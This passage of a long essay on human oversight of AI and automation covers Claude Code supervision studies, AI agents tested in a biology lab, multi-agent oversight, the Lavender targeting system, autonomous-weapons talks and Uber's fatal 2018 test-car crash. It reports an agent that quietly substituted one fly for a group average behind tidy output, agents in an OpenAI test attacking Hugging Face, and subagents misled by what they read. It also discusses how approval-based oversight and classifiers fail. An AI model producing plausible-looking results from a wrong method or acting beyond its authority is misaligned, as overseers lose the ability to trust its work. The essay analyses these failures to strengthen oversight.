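Many users had already loosened their supervision before the default changed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users.

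Anthropic attributes this to people changing how they supervise. New users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, as published in The Greek Courier) also notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the change may just be some users adjusting the product to a preference they already had.

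Experienced users' higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean they supervise Claude more closely. They may give it longer tasks, which involve more actions and so more chances to interrupt. Users also interrupt for different reasons. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

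Research from outside Anthropic gives less reason for confidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues of experienced developers who oversee coding agents. The developers relied on shortcuts, treating the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the software would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix.

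Both accounts could be true. Usage records show when people interrupted, but not when they should have. A developer who studies the plan, lets Claude work and interrupts it twice would look attentive in Anthropic's figures, but she would still miss the live database if the plan said only "run the tests".

### Correct results from a wrong method

Passi and Singh (2026) found in a computational biology laboratory that following a plan and passing a test can both be misleading. Their report for the research institute Data & Society, *The Oversight Fallacy*, describes how biologists and computer scientists there test Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and similar systems on ordinary research tasks.

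In one task, an AI agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average those values across the group. The output file was tidy and the numbers fell within the permitted range, so the researchers first thought the agent had succeeded. When they examined its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the true average.

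In another task, the software had to label whether a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, used a graph to check the analysis at a glance. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so if their lines on the graph didn't, something had gone wrong. But this check could miss an important error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so if the AI agent moved data between them without adjusting for this, every label would be off by one video frame and the graph would still look plausible.

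The researchers had time to find such errors because testing AI agents was their job. They examined the records after each run and could compare runs. A developer who needs to finish the checkout page has less time and may have only one run to look at.

The laboratory disagreed about how detailed its instructions to the AI agent should be. A short prompt left the method to the agent and made its mistaken assumptions easier to see. A long prompt, with intermediate steps and helper functions, risked doing the scientifically important work for the agent. The agent would also be of little use to other scientists if they had to spell out every detail before delegating anything.

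Passi and Singh conclude that an overseer needs knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing, control over it and a way to intervene in time. These requirements overlap with two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, epistemic access and causal power. Passi and Singh find that companies concentrate on intervention, partly because it is easier to add a confirmation prompt than to give a usable account of what the software has done. They want software makers to let users click on part of a result and trace the steps behind it, and employers to give overseers time, training and the authority to stop the work.

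### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Passi also co-wrote this paper, so it isn't independent of the fieldwork.

A person who uses an AI agent wants to finish her own task, but she also has to check the agent that is doing it for her. Each approval brings her closer to finishing, which gives her a reason not to check carefully. After many approvals, she stops paying attention. She also loses practice because the agent does the work, which is an irony of automation that Bainbridge described.

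The last step is training, in which companies use people's approvals and ratings to improve their models. If a tired developer approves a plan because it sounds confident and is easy to skim, her approval may count as evidence that the plan was good. The next model could then produce more plans of that kind, which would make careful review even less likely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever companies train a model to win approval and approval is no longer a sign of careful checking.

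The evidence is strongest for the loss of attention. In Anthropic's experiment, detection was lower in longer sessions, although the comparison was between different people. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on early brain-activity measurements from people who wrote essays with AI, and the colonoscopy studies gave mixed results. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and don't claim to have observed it in a particular product.

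They propose six groups of remedies:

- Add friction at important moments, for example by having the user write down her own view before she sees the AI agent's recommendation.
- Ask for fewer decisions, and show related actions together so that she can judge them as a whole.
- Monitor the quality of oversight by tracking review times and disagreements, and by planting known errors to see whether she catches them.
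- Train people to evaluate AI output, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- Limit fatigue through breaks, rotation and shifts.
- Choose overseers with the right expertise who don't benefit from approving the output, and don't reward them for speed.

As a rough estimate from Anthropic's figures, people would still approve about 83% of the planted commands even if breaks kept every tester at the early-session level. Breaks may be worthwhile, but they can't make this kind of review reliable.

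Asking for fewer decisions looks more promising. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A developer who sees every command and performs like the testers would answer about 7,400 prompts for each dangerous command she stopped. If she saw only the commands that the classifier flagged, and it missed 11% of dangerous commands and flagged 0.4% of harmless ones, about 18% of her prompts would be for dangerous commands, so she would have much more reason to read them. This calculation combines results from two versions of the classifier with an assumed rate of dangerous commands, but it shows how sorting could help a coding agent's overseer, as it may have helped MASAI's radiologists.

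She would still need to understand what she was reading. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that handing a decision to a person achieves little if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. They want AI agents to weigh how useful her answer would be against how much the interruption would disrupt her, and to allow for the possibility that an action is under way before she replies.

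The other remedies have drawbacks too. Mitchell and colleagues accept that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the results to judge performance. They also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Many Claude Code users already turn off permission checks, so more friction could lead others to do the same.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to their position. The first is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people can evaluate a search result in their own time, whereas an AI agent acts while its overseer is still trying to follow. They add that AI systems change faster than people can learn their weaknesses. The February usage study suggests that people do adapt, but we can't tell from it whether they adapt well.

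Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and activity logs can help, but disagree with those who argue that these will solve the problem. A tired person may not read them, and a fluent explanation can make her trust a wrong answer. They also can't change a schedule or a bonus scheme that rewards quick approval.

The third objection is that better-aligned AI systems will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such systems. Training on people's preferences may not produce such systems if those people like confident, agreeable answers and no longer check them.

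A more immediate objection, from Anthropic's experiment, is that a classifier can do the checking without getting tired. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for properties that don't require judgment, but auto mode's classifier also judges what the user has authorised. Most of the errors Anthropic examined were about authorisation, so it is still worth asking the user about that, provided the questions are clear and rare enough for her to think about them.

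### Limits set in advance

A developer could also answer some of these questions before the work begins. Baum and colleagues call such advance instructions a normative agenda. The shop developer might forbid any command that touches the live database and require the agent to ask before changing any past orders. Auto mode already has a simple version, with more than twenty rules about what to block. Users can add their own rules and specify which outside systems to trust.

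Limits set in advance can address problems that a person would miss when approving actions one at a time. For example, Baum and colleagues describe a research-group lead whose AI agent declines meetings for her. The agent may have a good reason for each refusal, but over a week most of the refusals fall on students, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would have approved every refusal if asked, yet she would object to the pattern, which she can find only by looking at the whole week. She can then add a rule that protects time for students.

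If a student complains, the group lead is strictly answerable to him, which Baum and colleagues distinguish from being to blame. She may be able to justify the refusals by showing that more urgent commitments filled the week, or to concede that the rules were inadequate but offer an excuse, such as a problem she couldn't reasonably have known about. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. The student is owed an answer even if no one can reconstruct how the software made its choices.

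The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that she can't be answerable for a harm she had no chance to foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that her earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm is enough, even if she couldn't foresee the particular case. This reply works best for people who can choose the rules and decide whether to use the AI agent. An employee whose company has made both decisions has had much less chance to take precautions. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that employers and regulators may limit what a principal can write into her agenda.

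Their scheme can fail in four ways, each of which could happen at the shop:

- In a specification failure, the developer forgets to mention the live database.
- In a translation failure, she forbids changes to customer data, but the system turns this into a rule about one folder.
- In a compliance failure, the system has the right rule and the AI agent breaks it anyway.
- In an inspection failure, the log shows that something went wrong but nobody reads it.

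The developer must answer for the first and usually the last, and the company that supplies the software for the other two. Both may have to account fully for the same harm. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity, where a larger share for one party means a smaller share for the other. They don't settle who should pay compensation.

Baum and colleagues also accept that a company could follow the arrangement only for show, keeping a well-written agenda and a schedule of inspections without changing what its AI agents do. They think their requirements would make this easier to recognise but would not prevent it. They say nobody should deploy a system for high-risk work until it meets the requirements.

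Inspection also requires attention. A developer who is tired of reading prompts may not want to read a week of logs, and Baum and colleagues have not tested whether people would do it well. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people take decisions about aims more seriously than decisions about commands, but it doesn't show that they can anticipate the dangerous commands.

### Supervising many AI agents at once

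All these methods become harder to use when several AI agents work together. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system in which one AI agent plans and coordinates while four others write code, run it, handle files and browse the web. The researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, a total of 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

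The messages may also be hard to interpret. A reader might see that one AI agent's answer prevailed without being able to tell why the others accepted it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, warns that communication between AI agents may drift beyond what people can understand, and that the volume of activity can overwhelm oversight before anyone can intervene. The report treats both as risks to plan for. Reading the messages faster would help only with the volume.

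In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) shows that the company learned of their likely role only a week after the attack ended.

Passing work from one AI agent to another can also hide who authorised it. In Claude Code, a main agent can give part of a task to a second agent. The second agent receives the instruction where a user's message would normally appear, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the main agent hands over the work, while the system can still compare the instruction with what the user asked for. The classifier runs again when the second agent returns its results, in case that agent read something that misled it. At that point, the classifier can only attach a warning for the main agent.

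These checks depend on one organisation controlling the whole system. Reid and colleagues distinguish this situation from two others. In the first, several companies' AI agents work together under shared rules, and each company can directly control only its own. In the second, a company's AI agents operate on the open internet, where they may deal with agents whose owners the company doesn't know, and there is no central authority to appeal to. The shop developer can write rules for her own AI agent and read its log, but she can't inspect or stop a supplier's AI agent that hers is dealing with. Baum and colleagues leave such cases out of their account of answerability because responsibility is then spread across several principals and the interactions between their AI agents.

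## Approving military targets with the Lavender system

Early in the war in Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers approved people as bombing targets after the Lavender system marked them as suspected militants. Some officers later told a journalist that they spent about 20 seconds on each person. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies much of what they said.

### What six officers described

For *‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call, published the investigation in April 2024 without naming the officers.

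The officers said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for them in the rest of Gaza's population. It rated people from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants, as Fortune (2024) also reported. At its peak, the list contained 37,000 people. Before the war, the army had targeted only senior commanders this way, but after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, it began targeting the lowest-ranking militants too.

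About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that about 90% were correct. The army then approved its extensive use. Officers still had to approve each target, but they were not required to find out why Lavender had selected the person or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." Officers mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

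Other software, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the men on the list and alerted the army when they entered their homes. The air force often bombed them there at night, with their families inside.

### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF answered in a statement to the Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts from Abraham before publication. Its version differs on most of the important points:

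| | Officers interviewed by Abraham | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that rates people as likely militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence sources |
| What the list means | Officers could treat it almost as an order | It is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| How officers check a target | They confirm that he is male, in about 20 seconds | Analysts must verify independently that he meets the legal definition |
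| How many civilians a strike may kill | The army set numbers in advance by the target's rank | Commanders assess each strike individually |

The IDF also said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that it "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. According to UPI (2024), military spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender a few days later.

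Some of the IDF's and the officers' statements can both be true, because the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. The army could have required an independent examination, and officers could still have finished it in 20 seconds. But the two sides disagree about whether the software predicts who is a militant and whether the army set casualty limits by category.

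The IDF's statement confirms that the database exists and that analysts use it to gather information on militants. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. In a 2021 book written under a pseudonym, an officer whom Abraham identified as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, proposed a machine that could generate thousands of targets in wartime. He wanted it to relieve what he called a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

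The figures of 20 seconds, 37,000 people and 90% accuracy come from the testimony of six officers. They had first-hand knowledge and were describing their own part in the killing, which gives them some credibility. But six people can't show how every unit worked, and Abraham published no log of approvals. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

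The evidence for the casualty limits is stronger. In December 2024, the New York Times reported that an order issued on October 7, 2023, let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Its reporters had seen military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. The army acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the attack but said it had continued to follow the law.

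### What fits into 20 seconds

At 20 seconds each, an officer can approve 180 people in an hour and all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five weeks of ordinary working days. If the officer spent an hour on each person, the list would take more than 18 years.

This explains why an army that wants a very long list might shorten the check. An officer quoted by The Conversation thought human review of every target was "not feasible at all." But the officer who called himself a stamp of approval said he handled dozens of targets a day. Even 90 would have taken him only half an hour. He may have had other work, but the number of targets he handled doesn't explain why he looked at each one so briefly. The procedure probably didn't require him to do more.

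Abraham reports that Lavender mistakenly marked police officers, civil-defence workers and relatives of militants because they communicated in ways similar to militants. It also wrongly marked people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, or who were using a phone that had once belonged to one. To catch such a mistake, an officer would have to find out who was using the phone that week, or what two men had talked about. He couldn't do that in 20 seconds, or learn who else lived in the house.

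Checking for a male voice would catch few of these errors, since most police officers and most people who share a militant's name are men. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. The check removes the 20 women, leaving 80 mistakes among 980 targets, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 8%.

The officers' reliance on the software looks like automation bias, but the army had told them to rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) shows how people respond to advice without such an order. The two political scientists asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answer after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system.

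People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Giving officers a short introduction to a targeting system might therefore make them trust it too much. But the participants were members of the public who faced no danger and whose mistakes killed nobody. Even with better training, the officers Abraham interviewed would not have known who was holding the phone.

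An officer defended Lavender on different grounds, telling the Guardian that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. He may be right that grieving soldiers would have chosen worse targets. To test this, the army would have to compare Lavender's errors with those of analysts working without it, as the MASAI researchers compared two ways of reading mammograms, but it has published no such comparison.

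### Decisions made before the approval

If the officers' account is accurate, most of the important choices came before anyone reviewed an individual. One was how broadly to define a Hamas operative. An officer told Abraham that the length of the list kept changing with the army's definition. When the definition was broad, the software also picked out police officers and civil-defence workers.

The 90% accuracy figure also depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold adds people against whom the evidence is weaker, so accuracy measured at one threshold may not hold at another. Even at the same threshold, the sample could be used only to estimate how many people were on the list by mistake, not to identify them. With 400 people in the sample, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, which is quite good for estimating a rate. An error rate of 10% would mean that 3,700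 of the 37,000 people on the list didn't belong there, though the army did not bomb everyone on it.

Senior officers also decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. Abraham's sources said the limit was 15 or 20 civilians for a low-ranking militant, and that the army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior commander. They said that for junior targets the army preferred cheap unguided bombs, which can bring down a whole building. The IDF replied that most of its munitions were precision-guided, and that its pilots released unguided ones at a calculated point to make them accurate.

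Using the tracking software also involved a decision about when and where to strike. The army chose to strike men at home, so their families would be nearby whatever the reviewing officer did. Hours could pass between the alert and the bomb, and one officer said the army sometimes hit a house after the target had left.

Armies commonly use such rules and call their orders on when soldiers may use force "rules of engagement". The rules give a commander decision authority over thousands of strikes he will never see. They can also protect civilians, since a limit of zero civilian deaths would have ruled out most attacks on family homes. Ynetnews quotes an intelligence officer who described constant pressure from above to supply more targets. Such pressure affects how people use the discretion the rules leave them.

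### Who made the decision

The reviewing officer presumably could have rejected a name, so he had causal power. But like the bank clerk with four hundred files a day, he lacked epistemic access. He was therefore not an effective overseer by Sterz and colleagues' test, even though nothing went ahead without his approval.

The commander who ordered the strike knew more about its likely effects because he had an estimate of civilian deaths, but he relied on others for the claim that the man was a militant. Lavender's designers had influenced that claim when they chose the training data. One source who had worked with the army's data scientists complained that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil-defence workers in the training data.

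On this account, perhaps nobody weighed the evidence about a particular man and concluded that he was a militant. The people who approved the list for general use decided it was accurate enough to act on, and the reviewing officer applied their decision. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. The system's critics in Abraham's account would say that measuring accuracy across a whole list doesn't verify anyone on it. A defender could answer that all intelligence is uncertain, and that an analyst with extensive evidence also acts on a probability. That answer works only if no better check was feasible, but the officers said the army had done fuller checks before it came to trust the system.

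### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We normally blame an operator who misuses a machine or a manufacturer who sells a defective one. Both judgments assume that someone could have predicted and controlled what the machine would do. A machine that changes its own rules through experience may behave in ways that neither the operator nor the manufacturer could predict. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them for that behaviour, and that society must therefore either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm.

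Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he considered three parties who might be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The programmers can't control what the weapon learns, and they may have warned the army that it would sometimes make mistakes. The commander doesn't choose its targets. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

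Sparrow's argument is weakest on the commander's responsibility. Armies already hold commanders responsible for artillery that may land in the wrong place, because they know the risk when they order the fire. Sparrow accepts this but thinks it becomes unfair as a weapon's choices depend less on its orders. Lavender, as the officers described it, is more like the artillery. The people who authorised it didn't know which men it would mark wrongly, but they knew roughly how many, and they could have demanded a fuller check.

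Marcus Schulzke replied to Sparrow in 2013 that responsibility is shared along the chain of command. Armies already divide decisions among people at different levels, who each answer for the orders and limits they set. Politicians and generals would answer for deploying a weapon, developers for building it carelessly, and field commanders for using it in the wrong place. In the case of Lavender, senior officers would answer for the accepted error rate and the casualty limits, and the reviewing officer for whatever he could have noticed.

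Even when people share responsibility, each can still have an excuse. The reviewer followed an approved procedure, the statisticians measured what their superiors asked them to measure, and the general relied on their figure. Baum and colleagues' view that one person's share doesn't reduce another's partly answers this, because it means the general can't use the reviewer's responsibility as an excuse. But outside investigators would have to establish what each person knew, and they would need records that RUSI says outsiders lack. Without those records, blame may fall on the last person to act.

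### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States doesn't require a person to approve every strike by an autonomous weapon. A Defense Department directive from 2012, revised in 2023, requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

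US officials have said that what counts as appropriate depends on the weapon, the task and the surroundings. They also distinguish judgment over the use of force from manual control of the weapon. A captain who expects a missile attack may switch on a defensive gun that fires by itself. Her decision about whether, where and for how long to activate it may satisfy the standard, even though she approves none of its shots. The directive also requires realistic testing and training, and senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

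Lavender had the opposite arrangement, in which someone approved every name but used very little judgment. The American standard is better in this respect than a rule that requires only approval, because it addresses the quality of the human contribution. Its weakness is that the Defense Department decides what is appropriate. It also applies only to weapons, so a database that recommends people as targets for weapons would probably fall outside it.

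The Defense Department and Anthropic disputed the same boundary in February 2026. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without people, though he didn't rule out such weapons in the future. The government ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

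The department said that it had no plans for the uses Anthropic feared, and that a contractor shouldn't decide how the armed forces use what they buy. The second point is reasonable, since voters can remove a government but not a company's executives. Anthropic's best reply is that it knows its models' failures better than its customers do. In effect, it wanted to be over the loop, limiting in advance what the software could do.

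But the limit concerned weapons that act without a person, so software that produces thousands of targets for people to approve is permitted, even if each approval takes only seconds. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column reprinted from the Financial Times, criticises the debate for treating human control as a yes-or-no matter.

### The UN talks of 2026

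Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On September 4, 2026, its group of experts agreed on "elements" for a future agreement. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the group's statement that lawful use requires human control and judgment. It also reported that Russia and the United States had weakened the text, which lost its references to predictability, explainability and traceability.

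States agree on human control but disagree about what it means. Russia told a preparatory meeting that each state should choose the forms and methods of control, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In another United Nations transcript, a delegate, apparently from Türkiye, says the wording doesn't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

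On October 29, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the treaty's members to negotiate an agreement. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, then proposed negotiations on a binding protocol, while the United States argued for a non-binding document that would be easier to update as technology changed.

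The review conference in Geneva ended early on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Members agreed that the experts would write an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but the Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity. The campaigner Beatrice Fihn described the outcome as "pushing the can down the road for two more years" in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report.

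The outcome is still a modest advance, because the experts were previously mandated only to list elements and must now draft the instrument. But the new group also has to work by consensus, so any member can block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028. Its next session begins on March 1, 2027.

An agreement based on these elements might not cover a system like Lavender. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), reports that the agreed description of autonomous weapons excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and timing. The elements call for measures against automation bias and affirm that responsibility cannot pass to machines, but only for weapons that fit that description. If a 20-second approval counts as choosing a target, those measures wouldn't apply to the officer who gave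 it.

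## Standing by to take over in Uber's Tempe test car

The intelligence officers who approved Lavender's targets were in the loop, whereas the operator of a self-driving test car is on the loop. She has to notice that the car is about to make a mistake while she can still correct it. On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Its operator had been looking down until about a second before the impact.

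### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's data and the video of its operator. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Shortly before 10 p.m., the car was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

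| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 | Detects a "vehicle" outside the car's path | |
| 5.2 | 45 | Changes the label to "other", standing still | |
| 4.2 | 45 | "Vehicle", standing still | |
| 3.9 | 45 | "Vehicle", moving along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | |
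| 2.6 | 45 | "Bicycle", standing still | |
| 2.5 | 45 | "Bicycle", moving along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | 44 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | 43 | "Bicycle" in the car's path; holds off braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | | Brakes |

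The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. Each time it relabelled Herzberg as she walked across the road, it treated her as a new object with no past movement. The software also predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

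### The one-second wait and the disabled brakes

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder or more abruptly than set limits allowed. Engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so they programmed the car to hold off braking for one second. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over, but the car did not sound an alert when the delay began.

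After the second had passed, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, even if braking hard would make the collision less severe, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The less able the software was to handle an emergency, the more Uber relied on the operator. In Tempe, she had a fifth of a second between the alert and the impact.

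Besides making the car wait before braking, Uber limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even if the car had started braking immediately, within that limit it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash, Uber removed the wait, quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up, and let the car brake hard to soften an impact.

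The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not able to prioritize one system's commands over the other's when they conflicted.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. If the driver had not responded, automatic braking would have avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, recreated the situation on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo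 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. Uber solved both compatibility problems within nine months of the crash, partly by changing its radar frequency.

### One operator instead of two

Uber told its operators to watch the road and the automated system, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard.

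Until the autumn of 2017, Uber divided this work between two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, and the other sat beside the driver and took notes on a laptop. The tablet made note-taking simpler, so Uber gave both jobs to the driver. Uber told the NTSB that this let it put more test cars on the road. Other companies chose differently. General Motors' Cruise, for example, used two safety drivers (Fortune, 2019).

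Operators now worked alone, so they had to look away from the road whenever they used the tablet. They also had no colleague who might spot a hazard or remind them to pay attention. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show, which she probably would not have done with a colleague in the next seat.

Uber had installed a camera pointed at the operator, which could have done part of the colleague's job. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked a recording of the operator in Tempe before the crash. Uber had rewarded her for her performance in late 2017, citing her professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

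### Whether an attentive driver could have avoided the crash

Four days after the crash, Tempe police repeated the drive at night with an officer standing in for Herzberg. The officer at the wheel could see the stand-in from 637 feet away. Nothing blocked the view, and the streetlights lit the road better than the car's dark video suggests.

Even an attentive driver might not have seen Herzberg when the radar detected her, because the car was coming out of a bend and drivers in a bend mostly watch their own lane. She would have been in plain view 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was on the straight. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. Overall, it estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding.

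The 1.9-second figure looks slightly strict. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the car's stopping time, 2.1 seconds, from the time left at full speed. But a car braking to a stop covers only about half as much ground in that time as a car at full speed, so the driver could have waited most of a second longer.

Research suggests that this was enough time to take over, though not by a wide margin. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in a 2019 meta-analysis and found that people took an average of about 2.7 seconds to take over from an automated car. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People took longer when holding a device or looking away from the road.

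Most of those drivers were responding to an alert, while the operator in Tempe would have had to spot the danger herself. But if she had followed Uber's instructions, her foot would already have been above the brake. Even late braking could have helped, because a slower car would have given Herzberg more time to get out of its path. So the NTSB seems right to conclude that an attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

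### Whether the job made attention likely

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and report its occasional double steps. Over a two-hour session, they missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter or more in each half-hour after that.

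Watching a machine that seldom fails is harder still if the person has something else to do. In a 1993 experiment that the NTSB cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about 80% when its reliability kept changing. When monitoring the system was their only task, they did well even if its reliability was constant. The experiment is relevant to Uber's decision to add note-taking to the operator's job, although her two tasks were lighter than those the participants had.

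The NTSB calls the problem automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a system less carefully than they should, usually because it rarely fails. Better software makes this complacency worse, which is part of what Bainbridge meant by the irony of automation. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. According to the operators, it was not unusual for pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, but the car normally dealt with them.

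Uber's schedule took little account of this research. Uber required operators to take a break only after 4.5 hours of driving, although it recommended one after 2.5 hours. After the crash, it required a break after two hours, still four times as long as Mackworth's participants took to get noticeably worse.

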